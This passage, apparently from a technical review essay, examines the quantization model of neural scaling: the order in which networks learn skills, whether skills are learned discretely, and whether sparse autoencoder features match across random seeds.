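So far, each skill's learning speed has depended on its own frequency and not on what else the network was learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Physics of Skill Learning*. They trained a small network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer task would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common task. They named this the Domino effect.

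To explain it they built what they call the Geometry model. It treats the network as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and each skill as a direction in that space. The further the point has moved in a skill's direction, the better the network performs that skill. The researchers can then try out different training algorithms and see how the point moves:

- Plain gradient descent adds up the updates for all the skills, so a rare skill makes slow progress from the start. The time it takes is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency.
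- Sign gradient descent moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to decide between up and down. A much more frequent skill determines nearly all of these choices until the network has mastered it. The rare skill then takes over, and it finishes at about twice the time of the first, however rare it is.
- Adam falls between the two.

In the Domino model, the limiting case where frequencies are very unequal, the network learns one skill at a time and spends the same time on each. Measured from the start of training, it therefore takes n times as long to finish learning the n-th skill as the first. The quantization model gives the same order, but the factor is n^(α+1) instead of n. With α = 0.4, the network finishes the hundredth skill after 100 times as long as the first in the Domino model and about 630 times as long in the quantization model.

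The difference may account for a discrepancy in the original parity experiment, where learning times grew as p_k^−0.81 and not as 1/p_k. For α = 0.4 the Domino model implies p_k^−0.71. The measured value, obtained with Adam, lies between the two predictions, as one would expect if Adam combines features of both algorithms. (The effect of this on the loss exponents belongs to a later section.)

A simplified version, the Resource model, shows why competition need not change the order. Skills share a fixed budget of updates, and each skill's share is proportional to its frequency times the fraction of it still unlearned. When half of one skill remains unlearned, only a quarter remains of a skill that is twice as frequent. The more frequent skill stays ahead throughout, however small the budget. The calculation assumes that all skills start from zero and are independent.

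Liu and colleagues also trained a network with 100 different seeds to output the squares of two numbers, x and y, where y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost every run, the network took at least twice as long to learn the square of y as the square of x, so the order of learning was nearly always the same for two skills this far apart in frequency.

The experimenters then split the network into two halves with no connections between them, one for each number. The two skills now took about the same time to learn in most runs, although the same hundredfold difference in frequency had produced a clear order in the connected network. The rare skill no longer had to wait for the common one, and Adam largely made up for its weaker gradient by adjusting the step size of its parameters. Competition therefore makes the learning order of skills with very different frequencies more repeatable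 only to the extent that they share weights, and nobody knows in advance how much the skills of a language model do so.

Competition has the opposite effect when a network is too small for everything it could learn. With more skills than dimensions, the directions in the Geometry model cannot all be at right angles, so progress on one skill helps some of the others and harms the rest. In simulations with 10 dimensions and up to 100 skills, the network never learned some skills, performed worse than guessing on others, and got worse at some it had partly learned.

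The skills that get left out depend on the angles between skills, which are random in the model. If the angles in a real network depend on its starting weights, small networks with different seeds will leave out different skills. This would fit the exceptions that Nam and colleagues saw when neurons were scarce. The same may apply to today's language models, which Liu and colleagues conjecture are too small for all the skills in their training text.

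The training algorithm also matters when there are more skills than dimensions. With 40 skills in 10 dimensions, the model trained with Adam learned many skills to a middling level. AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam with a longer memory for past gradients, gave better results on the more frequent skills and worse results on the rest. With Lion, the model either learned a skill almost completely or failed to learn it. Liu and colleagues describe which skills it learned as "somewhat random", since it failed some frequent skills and learned some rarer ones. These results come from the simplified model, not from language models, but they suggest that two laboratories training on the same text with different algorithms could get different orders, even if each laboratory's own runs agreed with one another.

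### Common skills that are hard to learn

The derivation of the data law assumes that every quantum needs the same number of examples, τ. If quantum k instead needs τ_k examples, the network learns it once the training set has about τ_k/p_k examples in total, so the order depends on both frequency and difficulty. For example, a skill that helps on 1% of tokens and needs 100,000 examples requires 10 million tokens of training text, while a skill that helps on 0.01% of tokens and needs 100 examples requires only 1 million. The network would learn the second skill first, although it is a hundred times rarer.

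The time a network takes to learn the parity of a set of bits rises exponentially with the number of bits in the set. There are 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32 but 35,960 ways to choose four, and the network gets almost no indication of which bits are relevant until it has found nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three parity tasks at once. Two of the tasks involved two bits each, and the third involved four bits that neither of the others used. The network learned the four-bit task much later than the other two, even though all three were equally frequent.

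Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. This is a problem for the claim that networks learn the most useful quanta first, since a complex skill can be very useful, but less of a problem for the claim that runs share an order. A four-bit parity is harder than a two-bit parity whatever the seed, so a large difference in difficulty should push every run of the same architecture towards the same order, though different skills might be hard for another architecture. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that usefulness sets the order. To test that, researchers would need to compare skills that are common and hard with skills that are rare and easy.

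When networks differ in size, the relevant measure of a skill's difficulty is how many parameters it takes up. The quantization model assumes that every quantum takes up the same number. Without that assumption, a larger network may lack a skill that a smaller one has, even if both are optimal. Suppose that skill A takes 10 units of capacity and reduces the average loss by 0.011 bits, while skill B takes 6 units and reduces it by 0.008 bits. A network with 6 units can learn only B. A network with 10 units reduces the loss most by learning A instead of B, and one with 16 units can learn both.

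Such reversals matter most when single skills take up a large part of a network. When a network has room for only some of thousands of small skills, the best order for learning them is roughly by gain per parameter. This order is also fixed, but it differs from the Q Sequence. A very useful skill that needs a lot of capacity would come late and appear only in large networks, despite being common in the text. The order in which skills appear as networks get larger could then differ from the order in which a single large network learns them during training, because capacity does not limit the large network.

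### Prerequisites

Michaud and colleagues list the assumption that quanta are independent as a limitation of their model. They suggest it might be better to think of quanta as a dependency graph, in which some skills build on others.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a dependency with another set of three parity tasks, all equally frequent. The first task used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. A network that can do the first two can combine their results to do the third, since the four bits contain an odd number of 1s exactly when only one of the two pairs does. The network began to learn the third task right after it had mastered the other two.

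This alone would not prove that the third task depended on the others, because a four-bit parity is harder and would come later anyway. In the control experiment described above, which used four unrelated bits, the network took much longer on the third task, so in the original version it must have made some use of the first two. The network did eventually make progress on the four-bit parity in the control, so a prerequisite in this sense makes a skill much quicker to learn but is not strictly necessary.

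Prerequisites can reverse the order that frequency alone would produce. Using the Resource model, Liu and colleagues simulated a chain of three skills, in which each skill after the first required the one before it. The first skill was the rarest and the third the most common, but the simulated network still learned them in the order of the chain. A prediction based on frequency alone would have placed the third skill much too early.

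The shape of the prerequisite graph affects how repeatable the order of learning is. A skill that needs two others comes after both of them in every run, but the graph doesn't determine which of the two comes first. That depends on frequency, difficulty and chance. In the parity example, the two-bit tasks are equally frequent and equally hard, so chance determines their order.

A skill may also have alternative prerequisites, any one of which is enough. In a simulation with seven skills, the seventh depended on all the others through such alternatives, yet the network did not finish learning it last. Two runs could learn such a skill through different prerequisites, and so at different points in the sequence. If the different prerequisites also led to different ways of performing the skill, that difference could persist in the finished networks.

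In all these simulations, the researchers chose the frequencies and dependencies and computed the resulting order of learning. With a language model, they would know neither and would have to infer both from the order they observe. Liu and colleagues call this inverse problem extremely challenging, and their models do not solve it.

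## Whether a skill can be half learned

A network learns its skills in a well-defined order only if it learns each one at a particular moment. If skills developed gradually throughout training, researchers could still rank them by when each passed some threshold, but a different threshold might give a different ranking. The quantization model avoids this problem by assuming that a network has either learned a quantum or not (QH1).

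### Loss, accuracy and circuits

To get the middle digit of 347 + 286 = 633, a network must add 4 and 8, then add the 1 carried from the units column. A network that can add digits but ignores carries will output 2 instead of 3. Learning to carry could be abrupt in several senses. The loss on that digit could drop suddenly, the network's top answer could switch from wrong to right, or the circuit that computes the carry could be absent at one checkpoint and complete at the next.

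Loss can fall smoothly while accuracy jumps. Suppose that the answers 2 and 3 share all the probability, that 3 is correct, and that training steadily raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss then falls from 3.3 bits to 0.15. Accuracy counts only the top answer, so it stays at zero until the probability of 3 passes one half, and then goes straight to 100%.

If the network first builds the part of the circuit that detects a carry, and only later the part that uses it, then in between half the circuit exists but the loss and accuracy are unchanged. Both may improve abruptly once the second part forms, even though the whole circuit took a long time to build.

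The scaling derivation requires only that loss drop abruptly when a network learns a skill. It doesn't require a jump in accuracy, and a circuit can grow gradually as long as the loss hardly changes until the circuit is nearly complete. But Michaud and colleagues also define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module", which is a claim about circuits.

### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for jumps in language models by running seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text that the models had not trained on. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. They recorded each model's loss on every token. On a monogenic token, which depends on one quantum, the loss should stay flat as model size increases, except for a single drop between two neighbouring sizes. Some tokens showed this pattern, but on most tokens the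 loss improved at several sizes.

In multitask sparse parity, the loss on an example is about 1 bit if the network has not learned the subtask and about 0 if it has. The Pythia models' losses on individual tokens did not form two clusters like this. Losses near zero were the most common, and became more so with model size, but the rest were spread over a wide range. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

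The missing clusters are only weak evidence against QH1. Tokens differ in how predictable they are, both before and after a network learns the relevant skill. Even if the loss on every token fell in a single step, it would start and end at different values for different tokens, so the losses together would fill the whole range.

The gradual curves are a more serious problem. Michaud and colleagues suppose that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several quanta each lower the loss a little, and that the network acquires these quanta at different sizes. A token that depends on five quanta could improve at five of the six increases in size across the seven models. With so few sizes to compare, its loss would seem to decline almost smoothly.

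Under this explanation, no curve would count against the theory, because a sharp drop means one quantum and a slow decline means many. Michaud shares this worry in his January 2026 essay.

Researchers can test the polygenic explanation by looking at many tokens together. A quantum is supposed to help on every token that needs it, so each small drop in loss on a polygenic token should coincide with drops on other tokens that need the same quantum. If researchers found no shared drops, the explanation would be unsupported.

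### The same tokens with other seeds

Even the sharp drops might be noise, because the 2023 study had only one run at each size. In the essay, Michaud selected tokens on which the loss dropped sharply between the 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter Pythia models, then checked how other seeds of the smaller model did on the same tokens. Many of them had made partial progress, whereas they should have done as badly as the first seed if the smaller size were simply below the threshold for a skill.

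Some of this is expected from the way he chose the tokens. A large drop between two particular runs can mean that the smaller model did unusually badly or the larger one unusually well. Suppose the typical loss on a group of tokens falls only from 5 bits to 4 between the two sizes, and single runs scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about 3% of these tokens would show a drop of 5 bits or more. Among 10 million such tokens, about 300,000 would appear to jump only because of the scatter between runs.

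The sharp curves therefore give QH1 much less support after this check, but the check doesn't rule out discrete learning. A token may also have an intermediate loss because it depends on two quanta and some seeds have learned only one of them.

Hundreds of runs of the same size, differing only in their seed, would give a much better answer. If one quantum decides the loss on a token, the runs should form two clusters, one at the loss without the quantum and one at the loss with it, and few runs should lie in between. At larger sizes more runs would belong to the lower cluster, but the clusters themselves would stay where they are. If learning is gradual, there should be a single hump that moves as networks grow. (A token that depends on very many quanta would also produce a single hump, so the test works best on tokens that look monogenic.)

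Testing whether a skill can be half learned requires the whole distribution of losses across seeds. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues suggested checking whether the average loss over several seeds falls smoothly, but it can do so even if each run learns the skill fully or not at all. Suppose the loss on a token is 8 bits without a quantum and 1 bit with it. If the share of runs that have the quantum rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as networks get larger, the average loss falls from 7.3 bits to 4.5 to 1.7, even though no individual run is ever near 4.5.

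Others could use the ten runs per size from van der Wal and colleagues to extend Michaud's check to more sizes and to see whether every 410-million-parameter run has the lower loss. However, ten runs per size are too few to show the shape of a distribution.

### Whether scoring creates the jumps

The dispute over emergent abilities concerns the same question for whole tasks. Wei and colleagues had stressed that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In response, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce the apparent jumps, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

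*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the simplest case, in which a model's underlying score grows slowly with its scale *s*, as *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark gives a point only if the score exceeds a threshold. The benchmark result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the model has not changed abruptly. Requiring a long answer to be entirely correct has a similar effect. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, gets 3% of five-token answers completely right. At 90% per token, it gets 59% completely right.

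*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that even under smoother metrics, performance jumps on modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks.

Michaud's essay discusses another reply, using a figure from Wei and colleagues on multiple-choice questions. As models grow, they first give more probability to all the listed answers alike, and only later give more to the right answer than to the others. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a probability of 1%, a medium one gives each 20%, and a large one gives the right option 70%. The loss on the right answer falls steadily, from 6.6 bits to 2.3 to 0.5. But the first improvement comes entirely from learning that the answer must be one of the options, and the ability to choose between them appears only in the large model. A smooth curve can therefore reflect two different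 skills, at least one of which may have appeared suddenly.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a direct test on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answer). All three began to improve only once a model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point. This contradicts the view that continuous metrics always remove the threshold. It does not establish QH1, though, because a skill that starts to improve at a definite point can still improve gradually after that.

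Neither side could settle the dispute with the usual plots, which show one run per size.

### Eighty or more runs per setting

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran a test close to the one Michaud has in mind, but with tasks instead of single tokens. In one experiment they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly. The share of runs with an accuracy above 20% grew gradually with size, while the most common result jumped.

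To check whether the scoring had produced the two groups, they replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously with the network's predictions. The two groups remained. Anyone who trained only one network per size could have found either a sudden breakthrough or a steady improvement on this kind of task, depending on the seed.

For language models they used a cheaper procedure. They took Qwen2.5, an existing model with half a billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. Each mixture had 80 runs with different random weights:

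- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format.
- With 10%, some runs stayed near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the result of guessing.
- With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

At the 10% mixture, the loss was also split, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). A model three times as large had no failing group at that mixture.

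These are the clearest signs so far that a language model can either have a skill or lack it. But the skill that separated the groups, answering in the right format, is very simple. The addition experiment tested networks on longer numbers than they trained on. Two networks can do equally well on the lengths they trained on and still differ on longer ones, so the split may show which of two methods a network learned. The quantization model, however, is about loss on the kind of data a network trains on.

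Zhao and colleagues plotted the training loss of 80 language-model runs and found a single smooth hump. We would expect this from an average over many skills, whether or not the skills are discrete. They also found something close to a half-learned skill on a grammar task with two competing rules. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently, while six-layer networks usually applied one rule consistently.

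### Progress before the drop

Even when the loss drops suddenly, the network may have been making progress for some time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied this using the parity of a few bits. According to the summary in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a measure of how closely the weights resembled a solution improved continuously, even while performance did not.

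Similar weights may not compute anything useful yet, so Naidu and colleagues looked for the intermediate results directly. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, such as binary addition and searching a graph. In six of the tasks, the best achievable loss stayed level or fell slowly over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped fast. For several tasks, they used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. As a baseline, they ran the same probes on a network with random weights.

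For the addition of 16-bit numbers, the probes could decode the carries at the early digits while the loss was still flat. Naidu and colleagues call such features quiet. To test whether the network relied on the carries, they erased the direction the probe had found. The loss of a network that had mastered the task rose from less than one billionth to 0.03. Erasing a random direction left it below one billionth.

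The erasure shows that the finished network depends on carries, but it doesn't show that the early version of the feature developed into the final one. Many quiet features became harder to read after the drop, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the network may have switched to a different representation.

These results count against the idea that a circuit is either absent or complete, but not against QH1 as the scaling derivation uses it. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, skills also grow continuously along an S-shaped curve, and the scaling exponents stay the same. Someone who tests only a network's answers could miss a skill that is already half learned.

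### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

The reverse can happen too, with a smooth loss curve concealing sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these with a method that they call POLCA. It relies on the fact that a training step moves the network in many directions at once, in a space with one dimension per parameter. For a small step, the change in loss on one example is approximately the sum, over directions b, of

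(slope of the loss along b) × (distance moved along b)

with a correction for curvature. They chose the directions in which the average loss was most sharply curved at various checkpoints. For each direction they added up the changes over training, which gave a separate loss curve for every token, and then grouped tokens with similar curves. Since a token has one curve per direction, it can belong to several groups. This is how the method handles polygenic tokens.

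They first applied POLCA to a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to digit positions rather than to carrying. The group with the largest share of carries had only 51%, while POLCA produced a group with 97%. Learning to carry lowers the loss on digits in different columns, but those columns also improve at different times for other reasons, so its effect is hard to see in the ordinary curves.

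The analysis of a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia was limited to 26 directions in which the average loss fell. In 22 of these, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

This evidence supports the polygenic explanation because it connects small improvements on many tokens to a shared skill. It is less certain how sudden the improvements were. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve bends most sharply, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. By this definition, 35.5% of the POLCA groups in the addition task had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, but this figure doesn't show how abrupt the bends were.

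A sudden fall in loss along one direction doesn't necessarily mean that the network improves suddenly. If the total loss on a token changes smoothly, either the fall is small or a rise along other directions offsets it. The models were also tiny by current standards, and computing the directions takes a lot of compute for larger ones.

### Recovering quanta from a training run

The most direct attempt so far to find quanta inside a network is *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026). The researchers began with parity tasks, where they knew the correct units. With 64 two-bit tasks of different frequencies, they got the same pattern as in multitask sparse parity, and the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a single task typically did.

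A second experiment shows how a task can be half learned even though neither of its parts is. Each of 32 tasks combined two parities, one unique to that task and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only that the answer is 1 three quarters of the time has a loss of 0.81 bits. One that has learned one of the parities can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0, but no better than chance when it is 1, so its average loss is 0.5 bits. In the highlighted task, the loss levelled off near 0.5 bits, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared parity.

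Whether learning looks discrete therefore depends on what counts as a single skill. The network learned each parity in one step, but the task as a whole had a halfway stage.

They then studied a case in which they had not chosen the units, a three-layer transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers as English words. For each word the model had to predict, they estimated how much each stretch of training lowered the loss. They approximated the resulting table as a sum of candidate quanta, each with a list of the predictions it affected and a curve showing when the gains arrived. They stopped adding candidates when the next one would have explained less than 3% of the variation in its layer.

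This produced 13 candidates. Three made nearly all their gains before the first saved checkpoint, so it is impossible to tell how sudden those gains were. The other ten arrived in separate bands between about step 250 and step 1,500.

They built a second, simpler model from these candidates, with parts that switch on or off for each prediction. It has 35.7% as many parameters as the transformer, and its top answer matches the transformer's 84.7% of the time. On new examples, 23 of its 39 smallest components matched fairly well with a simple description, such as a particular output word or a position in the number.

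The evidence for QH1 is that the curves over time looked like steps, even though the method allowed them to take any shape. The on-or-off use of each candidate is not evidence, because the method required it. The sum of the curves also closely followed the network's overall improvement (a correlation of 0.991), as expected from a method that starts from estimates of that improvement.

Minniti and colleagues have not tried the method on natural language, and they don't know whether different runs would yield the same units. Number names follow a short list of rules, which makes them one of the most favourable cases for the theory. The researchers acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

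### The weak quanta hypothesis

Michaud's essay also proposes a weaker version of QH1, the weak quanta hypothesis, on which networks learn only some skills discretely. This version fits the mixed results better than the original. Induction heads and answering in the required format would be among the discrete skills, while gradual learning would explain the improvement on at least some of the tokens that models predict better at every larger size. The weak version also doesn't have to explain every smooth curve by assuming many unseen quanta.

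The weaker version explains less, however, because the derivation of the power law assumes that all of the reducible loss comes from missing quanta. If discrete skills accounted for only a fifth of that loss, the shape of the loss curve would depend mostly on the other four fifths, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. A forecast based on how often a skill is useful would also apply only to discrete skills, and nobody can tell in advance which skills those are.

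## What counts as the same feature in two networks

To tell whether two networks learned the same features in the same order, researchers must first match what one network learned with what the other learned. This is trivial in multitask sparse parity, because the experimenters numbered the subtasks themselves. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and comparing weights one by one does not help, because shuffling the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's outputs.

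### Three standards

Two networks can have a feature in common by at least three standards:

- Behaviour: they make the same predictions on the same inputs.
- Representation: each has some internal quantity, such as the activity of a neuron, that tracks the same property of the input.
- Circuit: their weights carry out the same computation.

Suppose a story begins "once upon a time", and the words "once upon a" appear again a page later. One network predicts "time" because it has memorised the phrase. Another predicts it because an induction head finds the earlier occurrence. They behave alike on this input but use different circuits. If the story had begun "once upon a plim", only the second network would predict "plim" on the next page, so whether the networks behave alike depends on which inputs the researcher tries.

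Networks can also share a representation and behave differently. In the addition experiments of Naidu and colleagues, probes could decode the carries from a network that still got the sums wrong. Judging when a network learned the skill by its representation would give an earlier date than judging by its answers, so the two methods might produce different orders.

The first standard is enough for the scaling derivation, because loss depends only on predictions. Understanding networks by listing their quanta would require the third, because a list of one network's circuits is of little use for understanding another network that does the same things with different circuits.

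### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to find the quanta of a language model by grouping tokens by how the model predicts them. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which has one number per parameter, measuring how a slight change in that parameter would change the loss on that token. If the network uses the same circuit for two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, and the two gradients should point in similar directions. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens whose gradients had small angles between them.

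The method takes a lot of computation, so "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" applied it to the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, and to 10,000 tokens. The paper used tokens to which the model gave a probability of over 90%, since a model that predicts a token badly may have no circuit for it. It also left out tokens that the model could have copied from an earlier repetition in the text, because these were very common and the method grouped them poorly.

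With the number of clusters set to 400, many made sense. One contained the next number in various numbered lists. Its tokens were all different, so the cluster must reflect something more general than a particular output. Another contained line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width, where the model has to track the current line's length. Most clusters consisted of instances of a single token, but usually the model predicted that token for the same reason each time.

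Similar gradients are only indirect evidence of a shared circuit, and the method assigns each token to one cluster, as if predicting it depended on a single circuit. Researchers also can't compare gradients between networks directly, because the same parameter number has a different role in each network. They could check whether two networks group the same tokens together, but Michaud and colleagues did not use the method for this.

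### The only direct test of the power law

If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, its size measures how often the model uses that quantum, so Michaud and colleagues could test QH3 directly. They first measured how loss falls with model size across the Pythia models and got an exponent of 0.083, leaving out the largest model because it did not fit the curve. If α = 0.083, use frequency should fall with rank k as k^−1.083, so a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

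The slope was −1.24, measured between ranks 100 and 1,000 on a line drawn along the outer edge of many curves, one for each choice of the number of clusters. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

The result is also compatible with many other values of α. A slope of −1.24 means α = 0.24, nearly three times the expected 0.083, and with an error of 0.2 either way, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes 5 times as many parameters at α = 0.44, about 4,200 times as many at 0.083, and 34 million times as many at 0.04.

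The method also gave the wrong slope on multitask sparse parity, returning about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. That error is larger than the stated uncertainty. On language, the measured slope of −1.24 was already steeper than predicted, so if the method makes slopes too shallow there too, the true slope is even further from the prediction.

The sample was also small for this purpose. If the theory were right and the tokens had been a random sample, about five of the 10,000 would have used the 100th quantum, and probably none the 1,000th. The tokens were far from random, because the selection removed every token the model predicted poorly. And because most clusters consist of a single token, their sizes may partly reflect Zipf's law for words, which has a slope close to −1 whether or not quanta exist. The cluster sizes are very uneven, as QH3 requires, but the test hardly constrains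 the exponent.

### Sparse autoencoders

A more common way to look for the parts of a network is to train a second, smaller network on its internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder approximates this vector x as a sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + f_3 a_3 + ...

where a_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly the feature is present. The autoencoder has many more directions than the vector has numbers, but for any one token nearly all the f_i are zero. In the TopK variant, for example, the autoencoder keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The full set of directions is called a dictionary.

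These features are candidates for quanta because they can be listed, each is inactive on most tokens, and researchers can count how often each is active, which resembles a use frequency. Many are also easy to interpret, such as one that responds to adverbs like "often" and "sometimes". But a feature is a representation, not a skill, so its presence does not show whether it lowers the loss or by how much. Researchers also choose the number of features in advance.

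Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the list of features is at least repeatable. They trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, both for the direction that detects the feature and for the direction the autoencoder adds to the sum.

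On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. On the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. Even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

These experiments changed the autoencoder's random seed but kept the language model fixed, so the 30% match isn't evidence about whether two language models learn different features. It does show how little we could learn from comparing two models this way, because autoencoders trained on the same model, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. If someone also retrained the language model and again found a 30% match, the autoencoders alone could account for all of the disagreement.

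Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Each autoencoder seems to miss some real features.

### How 30% and 0.80 can both be right

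Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on the same Pythia model. This figure is the average cosine similarity between paired features, not the share of features that match. The same average can correspond to different shares above Paulo and Belrose's threshold. The share would be 100% if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, but only 60% if 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

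They also used half as many features and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Dictionary size strongly affects agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93% of features matched in an autoencoder with just 15, using nearly the same test.

| Study | Model | Features | Measure | Result |
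|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | share matched | 93% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | average similarity | 0.80 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | share matched | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | share matched | 30% |

Agreement is also higher for more common features. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the few features active on more than about 27,000 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.96, while the rarest, active on fewer than 2.4 per million, had 0.51. This makes it harder to test the quantization model with autoencoders, because most of the reducible loss on language is supposed to come from rare quanta, and autoencoders find rare features least reliably.

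Autoencoders can disagree even when a true list of features exists. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with room for 160. Each autoencoder recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between autoencoders was only 0.77. An autoencoder with more room than it needs can learn several slightly different versions of one true feature, and which versions it learns depends on the seed.

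### Features that split

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for commas might be replaced by one for commas in lists and another for commas after phrases like "a few moments later". Researchers call this feature splitting. It is a problem for any claim about the order in which networks learn features, because the features being ordered depend on the size of the dictionary. The same network would appear to learn one comma feature with the small dictionary, but two with the large one, possibly thousands of steps apart.

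*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that splitting is temporary. Under this theory, a model has a fixed set of basic features, and a dictionary too small for all of them recovers the most common ones. A larger dictionary should recover the same features plus some rarer ones, much as a larger network is supposed to learn more of the Q Sequence.

Researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector so that texts can be compared. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches in all five larger sizes. Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes, as splitting would suggest, but came back in larger autoencoders alongside the specific ones. Two autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.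 Both embedding models had already finished training, so the results show which features are common in them but not which ones they learned first.

### Features that lie on curves

Some properties don't correspond to a single direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, the same skill that the gradient method had identified as a cluster in the smallest Pythia model. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a curve. A family of sparse features divides up this curve, with each feature active over a certain range of counts.

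The model doesn't specify how many pieces there should be. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a simple experiment in which autoencoders reconstructed points on a circle. The autoencoders could lower their training loss slightly by covering the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc.

Two autoencoders may also divide the same circle differently. Suppose each uses three evenly spaced directions, with one set rotated half a step from the other. The closest directions are then 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and none would count as shared. With eight directions each, the closest are 22.5 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.92, and all would count as shared, even though each feature lies midway between two features of the other set. The model has one circle in both cases. If counting characters is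 a quantum, that quantum is better identified with the whole curve than with any one feature.

### Networks that researchers retrained

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test images correctly. The researchers showed every network the same images and matched neurons in different networks if their activity rose and fell together, so they didn't have to compare weights.

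Many neurons in the first layer had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network. Others had no close counterpart, with a best correlation of about 0.3. Matches were poorer in the middle layers. Part of the mismatch came from pairing neurons one to one. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, one neuron has no partner even though both networks represent faces. Li and colleagues found that small groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same range of patterns but divided it differently among individual neurons.

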